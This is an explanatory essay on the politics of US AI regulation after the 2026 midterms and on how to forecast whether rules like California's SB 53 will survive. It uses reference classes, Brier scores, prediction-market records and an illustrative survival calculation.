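Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Technology shares fell by about $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to Smith, though investors had other reasons to worry about a change of Congress. Beyer, the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran are setting up a House caucus on AI safety. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology after 1946.

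A majority does not let Democrats pass AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this leaves room only for light regulation. He writes for the Cato Institute, which favours that outcome, but he is right that any bill has to suit an administration that wants few rules.

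The veto gives each side something to trade. Trump wants Congress to override state laws, and Democrats want binding federal standards, so a bill like the FRONTIER Act offers something to both. Democrats who follow the safety groups would prefer the SAFE AI Act, but Trump has little reason to sign it because it would regulate the companies without overriding state laws. He agreed in June to voluntary tests of the most powerful models, though, and he has changed his position on a technology before, so his opposition could soften after another serious incident.

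Like the CLARITY Act, the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced if it has not passed when the new Congress meets. Smith expects the mixture of state laws to continue even if Democrats make progress on a federal standard. A deadlock in Congress would leave the state laws in force unless a court strikes them down or the states themselves back down, as Colorado did.

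## Forecasting whether an AI rule will last

Many people expect AI rules to collapse because they remember what happened with Uber and crypto. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials who enforced the law against popular new technologies soon gave up.
2. AI is a popular new technology.
3. So officials will soon give up on AI rules.

Both premises are partly true.

### What officials actually gave up

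Officials quickly gave up trying to stop crypto exchanges, ridesharing in Virginia and fantasy sports in New York, but they kept opposing online poker, Libra and supersonic flight. Because of the selection effect, nobody can say which outcome is more common.

They also rarely gave up all regulation. Virginia replaced its ban with insurance requirements and audits, and New York replaced its ban with a tax and rules for the contests. If AI follows the same path, it will end up with light rules rather than none. Some AI rules may already be at that stage. California's SB 53 began as a lighter version of the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, and legislators weakened it further after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

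A narrower version of the argument fits the earlier cases much better. In this version, officials usually give way when a service keeps running during the dispute and its customers would miss it. However, this applies only to AI rules that threaten to take a service away.

### How far AI resembles Uber

AI companies have hundreds of millions of users and a great deal of money to spend on politics. Officials have also applied old laws to them, as they did to Uber and Coinbase. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, argues in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025) that ridesharing companies deliberately evaded the rules and that AI companies are similarly trying to set the conditions of their own governance.

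Nelson recommends using existing laws as the quickest way to govern AI. One of her examples is the Federal Trade Commission's "Operation AI Comply", which brought cases over deceptive uses of AI. But new commissioners set aside the order in one of those cases, Rytr, within about a year. Agencies can start enforcing old laws quickly, but they can also stop quickly. Private lawsuits are harder to stop. New officials can't dismiss *Mobley v. Workday*, another of Nelson's examples, in which the plaintiffs argue that a company selling AI hiring software counts as an employer under discrimination law.

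The differences between AI and Uber matter more for laws like SB 53. Customers notice at once when Uber disappears and may write to the governor, but they don't notice when a chatbot's developer has to publish a safety plan, so the company can't easily rally them against the law. They won't rally to defend it either. Italy's order against ChatGPT did take a service away, and it lasted 29 days.

People also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe that would harm even people who never used it. That makes AI more like supersonic flight than like crypto. But sonic booms were real and frequent, whereas politicians can dismiss an AI catastrophe because it is still a forecast.

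The AI industry is also split over regulation, as the ridesharing companies never were.

SB 53 was also written for AI, so developers cannot argue that it was meant for something else. Pirker made that kind of argument when he said his drone was not an aircraft, as did Coinbase when it said its tokens were not securities. But a law written for AI can still fail for other reasons, and Colorado's AI Act never took effect.

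Rivalry with China is mostly a reason to expect AI rules to collapse, and it is a pressure that Virginia's taxi rules didn't face. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that America could lose its lead if dozens of states regulate AI differently while China has one consistent system. The institute favours free markets, and its argument doesn't show that a law as light as SB 53 slows anyone down. Rivalry has also produced rules, since it is the main reason for the export controls on chips.

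The argument from past technologies is strongest for agency enforcement under old laws and for orders that shut down a popular product, but weak for laws that require a few large developers to publish documents and report incidents.

### Will fear keep tightening the rules?

Others argue that AI rules will keep getting tighter because the public fears AI and politicians respond to frightened voters. In mid-2026, the venture capital firm Tusk Ventures told AI companies in *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* that today's regulatory environment is "probably the most permissive it will ever be". The firm's founder, Bradley Tusk, advised Uber in its early fights with cities. The firm invests in start-ups that face regulation, so it benefits if founders think politics matters.

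There is good evidence that the public fears AI. Tusk Ventures cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from March 2026 in which 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 42 percent a negative one. Politicians in both parties have responded, at least at the state level. Washington, Oregon, Maine, Idaho and Nebraska passed bills on what chatbots can say and do, and 24 states have adopted model rules on insurers' use of AI.

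Congress has responded much less. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reports that in late September, after a summer of AI incidents, the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

Rules can loosen as well as tighten when the public is afraid. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems while public worry was growing. It also gave companies until 2 December 2026 to watermark AI-generated content from systems already on the market, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). But legislators restored a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to remove. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law only weeks before Tusk Ventures' list of new state laws, which leaves Colorado out.

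Still, an industry that has won its fight with regulators can face new limits later. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to bar prediction markets from offering contracts on war, terrorism, assassination or a person's death. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* that it was the first bill aimed at the industry to pass either chamber. But the CFTC could already block contracts on most of those subjects, and separate proposals on sports, the industry's largest business, have not passed.

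Both arguments can be right. Broad, expensive rules may weaken while narrow rules about children or deepfakes multiply. If the Senate draft that Stan described became law, SB 53 might disappear even as AI regulation became stricter. Whether a particular rule will last therefore needs a separate forecast from whether regulation will tighten.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, the share of those cases in which the event happened. In 2024, forecasters estimated the chance that Newsom would veto SB 1047, the stronger California bill. One participant in the forum thread *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* started from a base rate of 15 percent, roughly the share of bills that Newsom vetoes, and wondered why a prediction market's estimate was so much higher.

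But most bills that reach a governor are uncontroversial, while large technology companies and Nancy Pelosi opposed this one. Another participant pointed out that Newsom wanted to be president and so had reason to care what national Democrats thought. Bills with that sort of opposition would have been a better reference class, but there are too few to give a reliable rate. Forecasters often have to choose between many loosely similar cases and a few close ones.

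On Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, the question *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed the probability of a veto rising to 75 percent days before the decision. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Manifold's 75 percent forecast for the veto scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06, while a forecast of 15 percent scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72. Someone who always says 50 percent always scores 0.25.

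One score is weak evidence of skill, because events that a good forecaster gives a 75 percent chance should still fail to happen a quarter of the time. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 repeals a 20 percent chance, about ten of them should happen.

Calibration isn't enough on its own. Suppose that three people forecast whether each of ten AI rules will survive, and seven do:

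| Forecast of survival | Average Brier score | What went right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent for every rule | 0.21 | Perfectly calibrated, but can't tell the rules apart |
| 90 percent for the seven that survived, 20 percent for the other three | 0.02 | Picked out the weak rules |
| 95 percent for every rule | 0.27 | Overconfident, and worse than always saying 50 percent |

### How good political forecasters are

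The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were on average barely better than random guessing and worse than simple statistical rules. In a later tournament for the US intelligence agencies, his team found volunteers who forecast well year after year. But most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, and Tetlock has written that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study fell toward chance about five years out. A forecast about an AI law in 2028 falls between those two time horizons.

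Legislative questions are easier to forecast in one respect, because "no" is usually the right answer. Only about 2 percent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law, so a forecaster can look impressive by saying no to every bill. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd's final forecast for a binding federal AI law before 2026 was 1 percent. No such law passed, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.0001, where 0 is perfect, but it took little skill to make.

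The timing of a forecast matters too. After the Senate removed a long moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, users of Metaculus, a site that combines its members' probabilities, gave a 0.1 percent chance that the final law would contain one (Metaculus, *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium*, 2025). *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) ended with a 99 percent forecast and resolved yes, but its score is little evidence of what forecasters knew when the question opened.

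Earlier forecasts on AI laws were less certain. In September 2025, the probability on Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was 52 percent, based on trades by thirteen people. Manifold also had a market on whether California's law on training data would take effect in 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Manifold, 75 percent, days before | Yes | 0.06 |
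| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold, 52 percent, September 2025 | Yes | 0.23 |
| California's training-data law takes effect in 2026 | Manifold, 52 percent, September 2025 | Yes | 0.23 |
| Congress passes an AI regulation law before 2026 | Metaculus, 5 percent, 2025 | No | 0.003 |

The two markets at 52 percent were hardly better than a coin toss only weeks before SB 53 was signed. The forecasters did well when Congress did nothing, but had little idea what California would do.

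Forecasters can also be right for the wrong reason. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, one trader argued that the moratorium would fail because passing it meant breaking the Senate's budget rules. It did fail, but Republican senators had already rewritten it to fit those rules. The Markup (2025) reported that it lost because some Republicans objected that it would encourage deepfakes, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. A trader who considered only procedural obstacles might have bet heavily that the next attempt to override state AI laws would succeed once it no longer faced those obstacles.

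Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* is still open. It put the probability that Congress would override state AI laws by the end of this Congress at 38 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent in March 2026. It would resolve yes even if Congress overrode only a few kinds of state law. Both figures now look too high, since less than a month is left and neither chamber has passed a bill.

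### Three public predictions

Platforms at least write down a probability and a deadline. Commentators often supply neither, which makes them harder to score.

On 25 March 2025, Richart Ruddie, who founded a company that sells privacy-compliance software, listed the AI rules he expected to survive Trump's deregulation in *The AI Regulation Pendulum Swings* (Ruddie, 2025). He wrote that export controls on AI chips were "likely to stay" because of Trump's hawkish stance on China. Seven weeks later the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, and by December Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China. However, Ruddie had named an older rule, from September 2024, and the United States still restricts chip sales to China. His prediction deserves half credit at most, because Trump's stance on China turned out to be a poor guide to what he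 would do.

The State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* tracks a prediction made in October 2025 by the report's publisher, Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The firm predicted that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order two months later, but it relied on lawsuits and funding pressure instead of a ban. The Supreme Court has not ruled on it, and the firm graded its prediction "Partial". Thirty-four people traded on Manifold's *SOAI#10*, a market on whether the firm would count the prediction as correct, and in April 2026 the market price implied an 82 percent chance that it would. The market's title left out the Supreme Court part of the prediction, which may have misled the traders.

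Air Street Capital deserves credit for publicly grading its own predictions. Its State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025. The predictions come without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The firm surely didn't mean that each one was certain, but if it had, the misses alone would produce an average Brier score of at least 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from giving every prediction a 50% chance.

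In late 2025, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that efforts to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the annual defence bill "seem unlikely to succeed". The efforts did fail, but this was a fairly safe forecast because the Senate had rejected a similar measure that July. Predicting that Trump would revoke Biden's AI order was even easier, since the Republican platform had promised it. The law firm Fisher Phillips reminded clients in its *FP Forecast 2026* that it had predicted the revocation.

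### Will SB 53 last until December 2028?

SB 53 is a good test case because people have tried or proposed nearly every way of ending a state AI law. A forecast needs a precise question, such as whether SB 53's main duties will be legally in force at the end of December 2028, with California willing to enforce them. Trump will still be president then, and California will have had a new governor since January 2027.

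The only prediction market on a similar question is Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* It stood at 50 percent, but only one person had traded on it, so it is no help in forecasting.

A forecaster can instead list the ways the law could end and give each a probability. The numbers here are illustrative. Each is the chance that the event happens by December 2028 if nothing above it in the table has already ended the law:

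| How the law could end | Risk | Chance that the law has survived so far |
|---|---|---|
| Congress overrides it | 15 percent | 85 percent |
| California repeals it | 3 percent | 82 percent |
| A court strikes it down | 7 percent | 77 percent |
| Officials stop enforcing it | 5 percent | 73 percent |

The final figure is the product of the chances of escaping each risk: 0.85 × 0.97 × 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.73. Congress changes or ends 4 to 5 percent of its own programmes a year, a rate that would give a survival chance of about 91 percent over two years. SB 53 deserves a lower figure because powerful people are trying to get rid of it.

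The largest risk to SB 53, and the hardest to estimate, is that Congress overrides it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that strong pressure to centralise authority over AI survived the defeat of the 2025 moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested transparency as one of the subjects on which Congress might start, though it saw some value in letting states experiment for now. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even a temporary override would matter. The June draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. If Congress passed something similar in 2027, the preemption would still be in force in December 2028.

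The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers most of the same ground as SB 53. But it would bar only "new substantive obligations", so a court might have to decide whether a law already in force counts as new. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, went further on 19 November by calling for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. If Congress passed that version, SB 53 would survive wherever it was stricter than the federal law, though lawyers would dispute which parts were stricter.

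There are few historical cases to compare. In 2003 Congress overrode most of a strict California law on junk email just before it was due to take effect. California's 2018 privacy law has outlived several federal bills that would have overridden much of it. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have displaced some state rules on driverless cars, and R Street laments that nine years later it has still not passed one. One override in three cases suggests a risk of about a third, but the cases are hand-picked, and the two unsuccessful efforts to override state rules lasted much longer than two years. A forecaster who gives the most weight to the spam law might put the risk at 35 percent, and one who gives the most weight to driverless cars might put it at 5 percent. The chance that SB 53 lasts would then be 56 percent or 81 percent, respectively. Trahan's change of position and the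 Democrats' new majorities make an override risk a little under 15 percent easier to defend than one well above it.

The risk of repeal is small because California's Democrats wrote SB 53 and it requires fairly little of companies. Doubling that risk to 6 percent would lower the final figure by only two percentage points.

**Courts.** California is an obvious target for Trump's order against state AI laws because it has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Legal experts told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) that the order rests on a flimsy reading of the Constitution. The Supreme Court made the argument about interstate commerce harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission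 proposed a policy statement based on a different theory, that federal law implicitly displaces a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

The better argument against SB 53 is probably that it violates free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California likely could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that requiring a safety plan also compels speech, although catastrophic risk is a less political subject than hate speech.

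The risk of non-enforcement may be larger than 5 percent, and it is the hardest to observe. If every developer publishes a plan and the state fines nobody, the law may be working, or officials may not be checking whether companies follow their plans. Reasonable people could disagree in December 2028 about whether the forecast came true, even if they had the same facts. The forecast needs a test written in advance, such as whether the attorney general has publicly refused to act on a documented violation.

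### When the risks are connected

The calculation treats the four risks as independent, and they probably are not. A shocking AI disaster would make legislators, judges and prosecutors all less likely to give up on SB 53, while a recession that officials blamed on regulation might make them all more likely to. If the risks rise and fall together in this way, the law's chance of survival is higher than 73 percent. The law can end only once, so when the events that could end it tend to happen together, there are more possible futures in which none of them happens.

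If repeal, a court defeat and non-enforcement happened only in futures where Congress overrode the law anyway, the law's chance of survival would be 85 percent. If no two of the threats ever occurred in the same future, the risks would add up to 30 percent, leaving a 70 percent chance of survival. This second pattern is plausible too, because once Congress overrides a law, nobody has much reason to sue over it. So if the four numbers are right, the connections between the threats can move the estimate only between 70 and 85 percent, a narrower range than the disagreement about Congress alone produces.

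However, one threat to a rule can make another more likely. Colorado replaced its AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have made repeal more likely. If California faced a serious lawsuit over SB 53, a forecaster should raise both the 3 percent for repeal and the 7 percent for the courts.
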